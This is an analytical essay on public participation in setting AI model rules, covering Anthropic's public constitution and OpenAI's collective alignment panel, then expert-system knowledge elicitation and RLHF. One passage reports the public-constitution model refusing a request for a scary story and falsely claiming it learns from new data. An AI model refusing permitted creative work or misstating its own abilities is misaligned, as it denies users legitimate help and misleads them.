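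*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because it gave the smaller group a veto, but it only protects groups that show up in the voting patterns. A community that is 2% of the sample and votes differently on a few statements won't form a separate group, so it can be outvoted every time.

The cutoff also removed statements that people disagreed about. Participants voted on one statement that a chatbot should put the common good above individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough agreement across the groups, so the constitution doesn't settle the matter. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. They found little polarisation overall, which they take as a sign of common ground, but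 they concede that people may agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it.

The finished constitution had 75 principles and shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Both models learned to be helpful from the same human preference data, which the public had no say in.

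The two models scored almost equally on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the models. On harmlessness, they gave the standard model a barely significant lead of 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

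On political questions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of American opinion than the standard model's, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. But a model can represent people without repeating their opinions. These participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and people with strong political views may well not want a machine to repeat them.

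Participants voted on the rules without seeing examples of how a model might apply them, and some of the rules had effects they may not have expected. One rule favoured the answer that is "least scary", and when a researcher asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused. The standard model wrote one. Another rule favoured answers that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter with more data, while the standard model explained that its knowledge came from its initial training and didn't change with new experience.

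Huang and colleagues picked these questions to bring out differences between the models, so the answers don't show how often they diverged. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for a specific principle.

### OpenAI's panel and the Model Spec

OpenAI asked people to judge answers and then inferred rules from their judgements. Its leaders had said that AI's goals and limits needed to be defined democratically, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic* when the company created a team to gather public input. By February 2025, OpenAI had run pilots with around 1,000 people. It said the pilots had influenced some changes to its rules but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

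OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller attempt. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each saw between five and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each one and gave reasons. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to reflect different opinions. Participants also scored prepared criteria for a good answer and could write their own.

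OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, by having GPT-5 Thinking read the Spec and rank the same answers. Participants' rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time on average. The differences were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure only approximates support for the Spec. As OpenAI points out, the Spec leaves room for interpretation, and the model had already trained on data related to human preferences. Where the Spec was vague, the model's rankings may have matched participants' because of that training.

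OpenAI then looked for changes that would reduce the disagreement. In one method, a reasoning model proposed new wording and tested whether the wording brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants.

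OpenAI staff weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and product changes already under way. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest, and said that proposals to change its highest-level rules were less likely to be adopted. According to summaries on two secondary websites, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase, OpenAI adopted new wording on political content but refused to allow tailored political content, and deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults.

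About seven weeks later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had said it would allow erotic content in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision by comparing it to film ratings and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". The decision moved the company towards the panel's view, but OpenAI chose the timing and was under no obligation to make the change.

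In January 2026, OpenAI released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of about 15,000 criteria from the same participants for judging answers to 986 requests, some prepared in advance and others written by participants. In a follow-up study with 982 people, 297 of them new, the answer that scored higher on these criteria matched the rater's preference a little over 60% of the time. The figure was similar for new and returning participants, which is some evidence that the criteria reflect more than the original group's quirks. Hitzig and colleagues do not report any resulting change to the Model Spec.

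Their figures also show that only about 17 people, on average, judged each request. Even if OpenAI had drawn them at random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 24 points either way. A study of 1,000 people can provide some evidence about broad patterns, such as disagreement over sexual content, but little about how a chatbot should answer a particular request.

Anthropic and OpenAI both ran surveys but used some of the language of a jury to describe them. Anthropic told participants in its instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but neither company chose participants by lottery or had them deliberate together. OpenAI was open about keeping the final decision for itself.

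### The case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that the demand is weakly grounded because these decisions don't call for that kind of democratic legitimacy, and that it duplicates existing institutions. He also argues that participation takes a lot of resources, which creates new injustices, and that it leaves moral problems that the public overlooks. He doesn't think participation is the right response to the injustices that motivate the demand, and would rather make the public bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

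Himmelreich's point about legitimacy counts against the jury argument but not the survey argument. A developer may want to know what people think just to build a better product, and González Barman and colleagues want varied raters partly because they expect fewer mistakes. His point about duplication is only partly convincing. Legislatures and regulators have a better claim to authority than any panel a company recruits, but the law leaves open many questions about what a chatbot should do, such as whether to write erotica for adults. His argument may be a reason to want more law, or to let the company choose, but it doesn't show that existing institutions have already settled these questions.

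The two exercises provide some evidence of what the public overlooks. OpenAI's participants considered one request at a time, so they couldn't see harms that arise only at scale, such as mass political persuasion. The company cited this risk when explaining why it didn't simply adopt their preferences. The American participants produced nothing close to Anthropic's principle that answers should be unobjectionable if shared with children. But Anthropic's staff also overlooked something, since their constitution had no specific principle on accessibility for disabled people until the public supplied one. This evidence supports consulting both groups, but not leaving the decision to the public.

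Cost is a bigger problem for a jury than for a survey. Collecting about 40 quick votes from each of 1,000 people is fairly cheap. A jury with a serious claim to make decisions would need time to hear evidence and discuss it, and for a worldwide product it would also need interpreters.

### Which public

Someone has to choose the population before drawing a sample or a jury, and a process that treats every participant fairly can still neglect people who were not eligible to take part. Huang and colleagues chose American adults partly because several of them lived in the United States and knew it well. Anthropic's own constitution had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The researchers offered participants a similar statement, that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives, but the constitution the participants produced does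 not include it.

OpenAI's panel was broader, but about a third of its members lived in the United States, which has around 4% of the world's population. Whether that share is too large depends on whether the panel is meant to represent everyone alive, ChatGPT's users, or everyone affected by ChatGPT's answers. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, too few to measure national differences precisely.

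A worldwide average can also drop local knowledge. One request in Hitzig and colleagues' data was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list of criteria for the answer included explaining the Islamic context of the practice, but another criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The shortened list, which kept highly rated criteria that were compatible with one another, left out the Islamic context. People in rural Senegal might have chosen differently, and they are better placed than most to know what an accurate answer would include.

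Users also aren't always the people with the most at stake. Another request came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. A survey of users would count the manager but could miss the women who apply for the job. They may never have used the chatbot, but its answer could affect whether they get an interview.

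## The view, from expert systems, that questioning people misses tacit judgement

Surveys and juries both depend on people being able to say what they think when asked. Engineers who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s found that getting experts to express what they knew could be the hardest part of the job. An expert system is a program that applies specialist knowledge, usually as if-then rules, to a narrow task such as choosing an antibiotic. Its builders could often question good doctors, chemists or engineers for months, but much of what these experts did well never reached the program.

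Critics inside and outside the field gave several explanations. Some are objections to rules, and chatbot developers can partly avoid these by asking raters to choose between answers instead. Others apply to any attempt to learn from people by questioning them.

### How engineers built a rule base

Knowledge elicitation means drawing out what experts know, by interview, observation or set tasks, so that a machine can use it. The people who did this called themselves knowledge engineers. According to *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge* (Stefik and Conway, 1982), the usual approach assumed that the knowledge already existed, that engineers could find an expert who had it, and that the expert could put it into words with an engineer's help.

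The best-documented example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on diagnosing and treating serious bacterial infections. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's own book about the project, describes how they worked. The engineer and the doctors first agreed on what the program would reason about, such as organisms, cultures and sites of infection. They then repeated a cycle:

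1. The expert told the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer edited the rules.
3. The engineer reran old cases to check that the program still handled them correctly.
4. If it didn't, the engineer discussed the problem with the expert and they went back to the beginning.
5. The expert tried new cases until the program made a mistake.
6. They corrected the rules and carried on until the program had handled a substantial number of new cases without trouble.

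One rule, labelled RULE200 in the 1974 version of the program, concerns bacteroides, a group of bacteria that live in the gut. It has five conditions: the organism came from the patient's blood, is gram-negative (it doesn't hold a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen, and entered the body through the gut. If all five are true, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that the organism is bacteroides.

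The user typed the rule in ordinary English and, when prompted, rated the certainty of its conclusion as 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. The program then translated the rule into its own format, stored the 9 as a certainty factor of 0.9, and printed its version for the user to approve. The translation changed the wording slightly, from the user's "you think the portal was the GI tract" to a statement of fact that the organism had entered there. Doctors consulting MYCIN could express doubt about individual facts, so the program could still account for the uncertainty, but the rule itself no longer included any reference to someone's opinion.

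*Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's final chapter, explains what the certainty factor was supposed to measure. It was roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before seeing the evidence and P(h | e) is the probability afterwards, then for evidence in favour:

CF ≈ (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Suppose there was a 10% chance of bacteroides before the doctor saw the evidence. A factor of 0.9 removes nine-tenths of the remaining 90 percentage points of doubt, which raises the chance to 91%. If the chance started at 50%, the same factor raises it to 95%.

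The question on the screen instead asked how certain the conclusion was. A doctor who went from 50% to 90% sure would naturally answer 9, although the formula gives 0.8. The MYCIN team later accepted that the factors weren't really probabilities. Each one combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of acting on it, because separating the two would have required more precision than the doctors were "willing or able to supply". The doctors needed only four or five levels of certainty, although the scale was continuous.

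The factors also had to work together. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x). Two weak rules with factors of 0.1 gave 0.19, just below MYCIN's 0.2 threshold for considering a conclusion. Thirteen rules with factors of 0.3 would have given 0.99, close to certainty, even though no doctor would find any single piece of the evidence convincing. The team had expected experts to write each rule without looking at the others, but some found it easier to choose a factor after comparing the new rule with similar ones.

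Despite this roughness, MYCIN performed well. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu and colleagues, 1979) reports a test in which eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing which came from MYCIN. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Interviews and rules could therefore capture enough knowledge to match experts on a narrow task. The specialists also disagreed considerably, rejecting even MYCIN's choices, the highest rated, about a third of the time.

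### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The Stanford group had noticed the problem before MYCIN, while building DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. Its first version had the atomic weight of carbon written into the code, so adding a new element meant rewriting part of the program. Storing facts separately made them easy to change, and MYCIN stored its medical rules the same way. *Knowledge Engineering* reports that this simplified the work, but "not to the extent we had hoped". Typing in a rule was now easy, and most of the time went into finding out what the rule should be. The group called this step a bottleneck because it limited how quickly they could build a system.

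One reason was that the knowledge engineer, by definition, knew much less about the subject than the expert. Experts simplify when they talk to a novice, and the simplified vocabulary is probably too crude to solve difficult problems. The hardest stage came at the start, when the expert had to work out how to organise the subject. The team built a program called TEIRESIAS to let doctors find and correct faulty rules themselves while looking at a specific case. They considered the experiment a success, but the infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely.

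R1, a commercial system later called XCON, gives some idea of the effort. It checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers, added missing parts and worked out how about 90 components fitted together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that the 1980 prototype had about 750 rules and that developing it into a product with about 3,500 took more than 50 person-years. That is roughly one extra rule per person per week, although the team also did other work, such as making the program faster.

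About half of the new rules refined what the system already did. The rest extended it to other computers or to new tasks such as laying out cables. The bottleneck therefore had at least two causes: experts had left things out, and the subject kept growing. That growth would have created work even if every expert had been able to state everything at the start.

Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, recalls a 1985 forecast that the expert systems market would grow more than tenfold by 1990. It didn't, but he doesn't think this proves the critics right. Companies had built the technology into ordinary business software, where people no longer called it AI, and the web offered other ways to find expertise. The industry's decline is therefore weak evidence about tacit judgement, and the critics need evidence of how experts actually work.

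### What people can't say

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". His simplest example is recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers but can't say how they do it.

He explained this by distinguishing what we attend to from what we rely on while attending to it. Someone who recognises a friend relies on the eyes, the mouth and the distances between them, but attends to the whole face. Attending to the details separately can even get in the way, as when a pianist starts thinking about her fingers and stumbles. If expertise works like this, an interviewer who asks for the separate grounds of a judgement is asking for something the expert never considers separately. A doctor, for example, may see that a patient is seriously ill before noticing any one sign.

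Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often give reasons that sound convincing but had no part in the decision. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked people in a shop which pair was the best quality. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right, and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

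They also discussed an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, which is closer to expert work. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and set one of the cords swinging by brushing against it, apparently by accident. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but most didn't mention the hint when they explained how they had done it.

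Nisbett and Wilson think people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it. This would explain why outsiders who only hear about an experiment tend to give the same reasons as those who took part. It also means reported reasons are often correct, because the plausible cause is often the real one.

These two arguments predict different faults in a rule base. If Polanyi is right, the rules will have gaps, and testing on new cases should reveal some of them. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, some rules will contain the wrong reason. Such a rule can work well on ordinary cases, where the stated reason and the real one occur together, but fail on an unusual case. But Nisbett and Wilson's evidence comes from ordinary people doing unfamiliar or trivial things, such as choosing among four identical pairs of stockings, where nobody could have had a good reason for their preference.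 Doctors learn many of their criteria explicitly and have to explain their decisions to colleagues, so they can probably report more of their reasons than shoppers can. MYCIN's results suggest that the reasons they can report are enough for some tasks.

### One expert for a whole field

Even an expert who could explain everything they know might not know everything the system needs. Mittal and Dym (1985), in *Knowledge Acquisition from Multiple Experts*, observed that projects often worked with a single expert, and argued that this made it hard to judge whether the task suited an expert system and to obtain the detailed knowledge required. They described their article as anecdotal, with anecdotes from building systems.

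Mittal had worked on Pride, a Xerox system that helped engineers design the mechanisms that carry paper through copiers. The project began by studying how a group of these engineers solved problems. Bobrow and colleagues report that the engineers' knowledge differed in several ways:

- Some knew about rollers, others about belts or vacuum systems.
- Some specialised in one part of the job, such as choosing materials, clearing jams or estimating costs.
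- Some could produce a plausible design but couldn't work out whether it would meet the requirements, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs.
- Some knew only the standard approaches, while others could explain the trade-offs behind them.

These differences were clearest on unusual problems. An engineer interviewed alone might therefore have described routine designs well, and the project team might not have noticed what was missing until the system faced a difficult design. Pride had two regular expert advisers, one on designing paper transports and one on analysing mechanical systems.

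Medical experts knew different things, and they also disagreed about the same things. *Major Lessons from This Work* mentions "strong disagreements among experts" over how to state what was known about infections. RULE200 can hold only one certainty factor. If one doctor would say 0.9 and another 0.5, the engineer can choose one of those figures or use 0.7, which neither doctor gave. A doctor who reads the rule later can't tell that the two disagreed.

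Relying on one expert is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce that person's work. Gaines describes an expert system that the drug company Eli Lilly used to monitor its fermentation tanks. An employee called Phil tested it for a few weeks, until he was satisfied that it reached the same conclusions he would have from the same data. It then saved him 40 hours a month, and his colleagues nicknamed it "Phil in a box". The system paged Phil or an assistant whenever it found a problem or couldn't reach a firm conclusion. Phil's agreement was the right test because nobody needed the system to represent fermentation specialists in general. If the company had sold it as the judgement of the whole profession, it would have needed a different test.

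### What engineers took knowledge to be

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years in AI laboratories, observing and interviewing knowledge engineers. She collaborated with Bruce Buchanan, who had helped build DENDRAL and MYCIN. Their paper, *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989), identified pitfalls in how engineers conducted interviews and in how they thought about the task. An engineer who improved only the interviewing could still go wrong by misunderstanding what the interview was for.

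Forsythe developed the second point in her 1993 article *Engineering Knowledge*. The engineers she studied tended to treat knowledge as something a person either has or lacks, held in an individual's mind, made up of rules the person is aware of, and true everywhere. Anthropologists expect much of what people know to be shared, unspoken and tied to a particular place and way of working. They also expect people's descriptions of their work to differ from what they do, so they watch people work as well as asking them about it, while an engineer who relies on interviews gets only the descriptions.

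For example, when Forsythe asked the engineers about their own work, they talked about building systems and solving problems, and tended not to count meetings, messages and administration, although these took up much of the day. People who leave out the social side when describing their own work are unlikely to notice when a doctor does the same. Forsythe thought this helped explain why expert systems often failed suddenly on cases slightly outside their subject. Engineers saw a technical problem, but she thought they had also left out background knowledge because they took it for granted. Designers' unexamined assumptions about users and knowledge are also a central concern of *Studying Those Who Study Us*, the collection of her essays published after her death in 1997.

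One MYCIN rule was against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to young children. It left out the reason, which is that tetracycline binds to growing teeth and stains them, and people mind having stained teeth. A doctor who knows this can see that the rule should be broken if a child might die without the drug. A program that has only the rule can't weigh the chemical and social reasons behind it. *Major Lessons from This Work* points out that an expert can sometimes expand such a rule to include the missing causes. That takes more rules, and the engineer first has to realise that something is missing.

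Forsythe's criticism doesn't apply equally to everyone who built expert systems. MYCIN's builders spent considerable time trying to understand how doctors saw diagnosis and treatment as a whole, and they described medical knowledge as incomplete, imprecise and a matter of judgement. Forsythe also studied a limited number of laboratories, and she described the engineers' assumptions rather than testing whether a system built from observation worked better than one built from interviews.

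MYCIN's history gives her some support, though, because choosing the right drug was only one part of being useful to a busy doctor. The team had planned to test the program on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978 despite its good results. They say this was because they had learned how hard it is to introduce such a program into clinical practice.

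### Expertise that belongs to a community

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, made the most radical criticism in *Artificial Experts* (1990). Mittal and Dym thought a project might need several experts because each knew only part of the subject. Collins thought the knowledge belonged to the community, and individuals could use it only by taking part in that community. Language is the easiest example. No speaker decides what counts as correct English, and anyone who spent 50 years away from other English speakers would come back sounding old-fashioned. Fluent speakers keep up with changes in the language by talking to other people, mostly without noticing.

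His evidence came partly from a study he published in 1974 of scientists trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using written instructions alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. Collins later described how some of the knowledge passed between them without either side knowing it. The length of one electrical lead turned out to matter, and visitors who copied a working laser copied its short lead too. An interviewer couldn't have learned this from the builders, because they didn't yet know the length mattered.

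Collins also drew on Wittgenstein's argument that a rule can't contain complete instructions for its own use. RULE200 applies only if the organism is a rod, but some bacteria are so short that they look almost round, so someone has to look down a microscope and decide. A definition of "rod" would help with some of these cases, but its own terms would also need interpreting. Laboratory staff can decide because they have learned from colleagues what people in their field call a rod.

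An obvious objection is that programs like XCON worked. By 1986 it was handling more than 97% of orders for one family of VAX computers, without being part of a community. Collins could accept this. He thought that machines could do well at tasks people deliberately do the same way every time, and that users often supply what a machine lacks without noticing. For example, a calculator converts 69 inches to 175.26 centimetres, but the user has to know that people don't give their height to a tenth of a millimetre.

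XCON had similar help from a group at the company, which Bobrow and colleagues describe as sorting reported problems into types, with a particular person responsible for correcting each type. These people kept the rules in line with what the company's engineers currently thought was right, and without them the system would soon have gone out of date. This suggests that asking people once is not enough, though it doesn't prove that no machine could learn a community's standards.

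### How knowledge engineers responded

Many knowledge engineers changed their methods in response to these problems. Some stopped asking experts for general explanations and had them think aloud while working on a real case. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended this approach against Nisbett and Wilson. They argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking during a task, and that unreliable reports mostly come from asking people later why they did something, which invites them to guess.

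The method still misses whatever the expert does without conscious attention, which tends to include the most practised skills. Recording and analysis also take a long time, which encourages researchers to study very few people. Stanford researchers used the method to model one doctor's diagnostic reasoning when they built NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN.

Repertory grids, which engineers borrowed from the psychologist George Kelly, get at distinctions that experts don't think to mention. The interviewer presents three cases and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The answer becomes a scale, and the expert then scores every case on it. Bradshaw, Ford and colleagues (1993), in *Beyond the Repertory Grid*, give an example from heart diagnosis, with eight conditions and six scales. Four of the conditions look like this:

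| Scale (1 to 3) | Normal | Heart muscle disease | Valve disease | Poor blood supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central crescent → displaced or absent | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| No blue fingers → blue finger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Concentric → asynchronous | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Intact → interrupted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Improves with exercise → worsens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Symmetric → asymmetric | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

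The expert didn't mention the "blue finger", which turned out to be the key to the diagnosis, until he had completed a grid. A grid can also show where something is missing. In this one, heart muscle disease and valve disease differ by only one point on one scale, so the interviewer could ask what else separates them. Bradshaw and colleagues say experts often discover things this way instead of just recording what they already knew. That partly answers Polanyi, since the right comparison can help people say something they couldn't say before. But the scales still consist of features the expert can name, and the interviewer has to choose which cases to compare.

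Paul Compton and Bob Jansen came closer to giving up on general explanations. They had worked on maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an Australian system that interpreted thyroid tests, and found that experts' reasons changed with the case in front of them. In *A philosophical basis for knowledge acquisition* (1990), they argued that when experts explain a conclusion, they make up a justification that suits the particular context rather than report how they reached it.

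With their method, ripple-down rules, experts give only such justifications. Suppose a system for judging the condolence notes from earlier has the rule "if the note mentions the dead man and offers help, accept it". It accepts a note that does both but also asks about the will. The expert rejects this note and has to give a feature that distinguishes it from an earlier one that the rule correctly accepted, such as "it mentions money". The system adds this as an exception that applies only when the first rule has accepted a note. If the system later wrongly rejects a note offering to lend money for the funeral, the expert adds an exception to the exception.

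The expert never has to define a good condolence note. Each correction also leaves earlier decisions unchanged, because the new condition can't be true of the cases the rule already handled correctly. But the corrections are local, so if a different rule accepts another note about the will, the expert has to make the same correction again. The expert also has to name some difference between the two notes, and a program that can't recognise hollowness can't use "it sounds hollow".

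By the early 1990s, many in the field had also stopped seeing their work as extracting or transferring knowledge that was already in the expert's head in a usable form. Bradshaw and colleagues describe it instead as modelling, in which the engineer and the expert work together to build a description of the subject. A model can be useful without copying anyone's thoughts, so engineers no longer had to claim that doctors reason with rules like RULE200. This is a good answer to the charge that they misunderstood the mind. It helps less if the finished system is meant to have the expert's judgement, because a model may leave out exactly the part that the expert can't describe.

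The response to relying on a single expert was to bring in several, and there is some experimental evidence in its favour. O'Leary's *Knowledge Acquisition from Multiple Experts* (1998), which shares its main title with Mittal and Dym's article, compared the probabilities that people gave individually with those that groups gave. Participants estimated how likely A was, how likely B was, how likely A was given B, and how likely B was given A. These four numbers have to fit together:

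P(A | B) / P(B | A) = P(A) / P(B)

If A is more likely than B, then A given B must be more likely than B given A. Suppose 30% of patients have a fever, 10% have a certain infection and 6% have both. Then 60% of the infected patients have a fever, but only 20% of the feverish patients have the infection. An expert is inconsistent if they say that fever is more common than the infection, but that feverish patients are more likely to have the infection than infected patients are to have a fever. An expert system could easily inherit this mistake, because doctors often learn how frequently a disease causes a symptom, while the rule depends on how frequently patients with the symptom have the disease.

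Groups put the probabilities in a correct order more often than individuals did, and O'Leary concluded that engineers are more likely to get correct probabilities from groups. The result shows more directly that groups are more consistent, but a group can give four consistent numbers that are all wrong. The question also had a logically correct answer. When doctors disagree about how cautious to be with a sick child, by contrast, a group may reach agreement because one member is more senior or more stubborn, and no formula will show whether the agreement is an improvement.

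### Which objections apply beyond rules

The objection that experts can't state all the grounds for their judgements applies mainly to rules, because rules have to be stated. A rater who can't explain what is wrong with a condolence note can still reject it. The problem returns if developers ask experts to write down criteria for grading answers. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence, unlike Polanyi's argument, casts doubt on choices as well as explanations, because the order of the stockings influenced which ones the shoppers chose. Separate evidence is needed to show whether something similar happens when raters choose between two answers.

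Mittal and Dym's objection applies to choices as well as rules, because a dataset of one doctor's choices leaves out what other doctors know, just as that doctor's rules would. Replacing rules with choices may make the omission harder to notice. The Pride team could see that their experts talked about different parts of a paper transport, but a list of preferred answers doesn't show which considerations never occurred to anyone.

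Part of Forsythe's objection is specific to rules, and part applies to any questioning. A rule like the one about tetracycline is especially likely to be recorded without its reasons and exceptions, and a language model trained on a huge amount of text has far more background knowledge than MYCIN, which had only what people typed into it. But Forsythe was also concerned about questioning people away from where they use their knowledge. A manager who has worked with the bereaved colleague for ten years would know whether the colleague would welcome a joke. A rater who sees only the request and two drafts doesn't know this, and might not think to ask.

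Collins's objection applies to any method that questions people one at a time and then stops. Hiring more raters adds individual opinions, but it doesn't reproduce the conversations in which a profession or a neighbourhood works out what it considers acceptable, or update the data when those standards change. Discussion among experts and regular correction of new cases come closer to doing this, but both cost more than collecting independent choices.

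Polanyi considered a way for people to communicate what they can't describe. The police had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. A witness who couldn't describe a suspect's face could pick out the features that matched, and the police could assemble a reasonable likeness. Polanyi pointed out that witnesses still couldn't say how they matched the pictures to their memory. They didn't need to, provided that the collection contained matching features.

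## Does choosing between two answers capture tacit judgement?

Police witnesses who couldn't describe a face could still convey it by choosing from pictures they were given. Choosing between two drafts may likewise let raters convey judgements they can't put into words. A reward model trained on thousands of these choices may score hollow condolence notes lower, even though nobody has defined hollowness.

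*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a way of using human preferences where an explicit reward function would be hard to write. In an early demonstration, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define by joint angles and speeds. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 of these choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to train the robot.

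That person had a clear idea of a backflip before seeing any clips. Lambert and colleagues point out that RLHF assumes people's preferences exist and can be measured, although preferences change with experience. They also mention a minority of economists who think preferences are too hard to measure, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer and wish they didn't. A single choice doesn't show which of those two preferences the developer should follow.

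Since raters' reasons usually go unrecorded, the reward model also has to infer them from the choices. If the plain notes in a dataset are usually short, the model can predict many of the choices from length alone. MYCIN's rule about bacteroides stated five conditions in one sentence. Working out from comparisons which of five possible conditions matter would take at least five well-chosen ones, even with a rater who never made a mistake, because there are 32 possible combinations. Real raters often disagree, so it would take many more.

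### Models fitted to judges

Long before chatbots, psychologists tested whether a person's past judgements contain usable knowledge. They gave a judge a set of cases described by numbers and recorded the judgements, which the judge didn't have to explain. They then fitted a linear formula to predict those judgements by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. By 1970, about ten years of this research had shown that, for many common clinical decisions, such a formula could predict a judge's responses roughly as well as the judge's consistency allowed.

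Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether the formula could be more accurate than the judge it came from. He reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones, in a sample of 861, using 11 scores per patient from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. The patients' diagnoses were based on more extensive information. The psychologists' judgements correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28 on average, and the formulas fitted to those judgements at 0.31. The formulas were usually still more accurate when Goldberg built them from a small set of cases and compared them with the psychologists on new ones.

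A copy can beat the original because the formula applies the judge's usual weights every time, while the judge gets tired or distracted. To see how this works, divide a judge's ratings into the part that the formula predicts and the remainder. If s is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula's predictions, then:

judge's accuracy = s × formula's accuracy + √(1 − s²) × remainder's accuracy

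Accuracy here means correlation with the diagnosis. Suppose s is 0.8 and the formula's accuracy is 0.31. The first term is then about 0.25, and the remainder has a weight of 0.6. The remainder needs an accuracy of only about 0.05 for the judge to reach 0.28, and about 0.10 for the judge to match the formula. The judge is therefore less accurate than the formula if the remainder is mostly error, even if it also contains some insight.

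This is good evidence that people's decisions can reveal what they know without an interview. It is weaker evidence that decisions reveal *tacit* knowledge, because a simple formula keeps only the regular part of the judgement. The formulas outperformed the psychologists because they discarded more error than insight, but some of what they discarded was useful. Goldberg found that what the linear formulas missed in the judgements was related to what a linear formula missed in the diagnoses, which suggests that the psychologists had noticed real patterns too complicated for a weighted sum.

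The weights may not have mattered much either. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared formulas whose weights nobody had tuned to the outcome. On the same patients, random weights that pointed in the right direction averaged 0.30, and equal weights reached 0.34. Much of the expertise seems to have been knowing which scores to look at and whether a high one was a good or bad sign. Researchers gave the formula the 11 scores in advance, while a reward model has to learn from the text what matters.

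A reward model is also far more flexible than a linear formula, so it could learn some of the complicated patterns that Goldberg's formulas missed, as well as mistakes that raters share. Patients' diagnoses provided a way to check both the psychologists' judgements and the formulas. There is no comparable check for ratings of something like a condolence note, so when a reward model disagrees with its raters, a developer usually can't tell whether it has removed their errors or lost their insight.

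### Answers with no settled opinion behind them

Goldberg's psychologists had trained for the judgement they were making, but people also answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people asked the same question months apart gave answers that were close to random. He called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and answers change considerably when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

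Other people form a judgement only when someone asks for one. This is a constructed preference, and it depends on what the question brings to mind. Doctors and patients respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", though the two are the same. The form of the answer matters too. In experiments from 1971, people often chose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. A developer could therefore get opposite rankings from the same people depending on whether it asked them to choose or to give a number.

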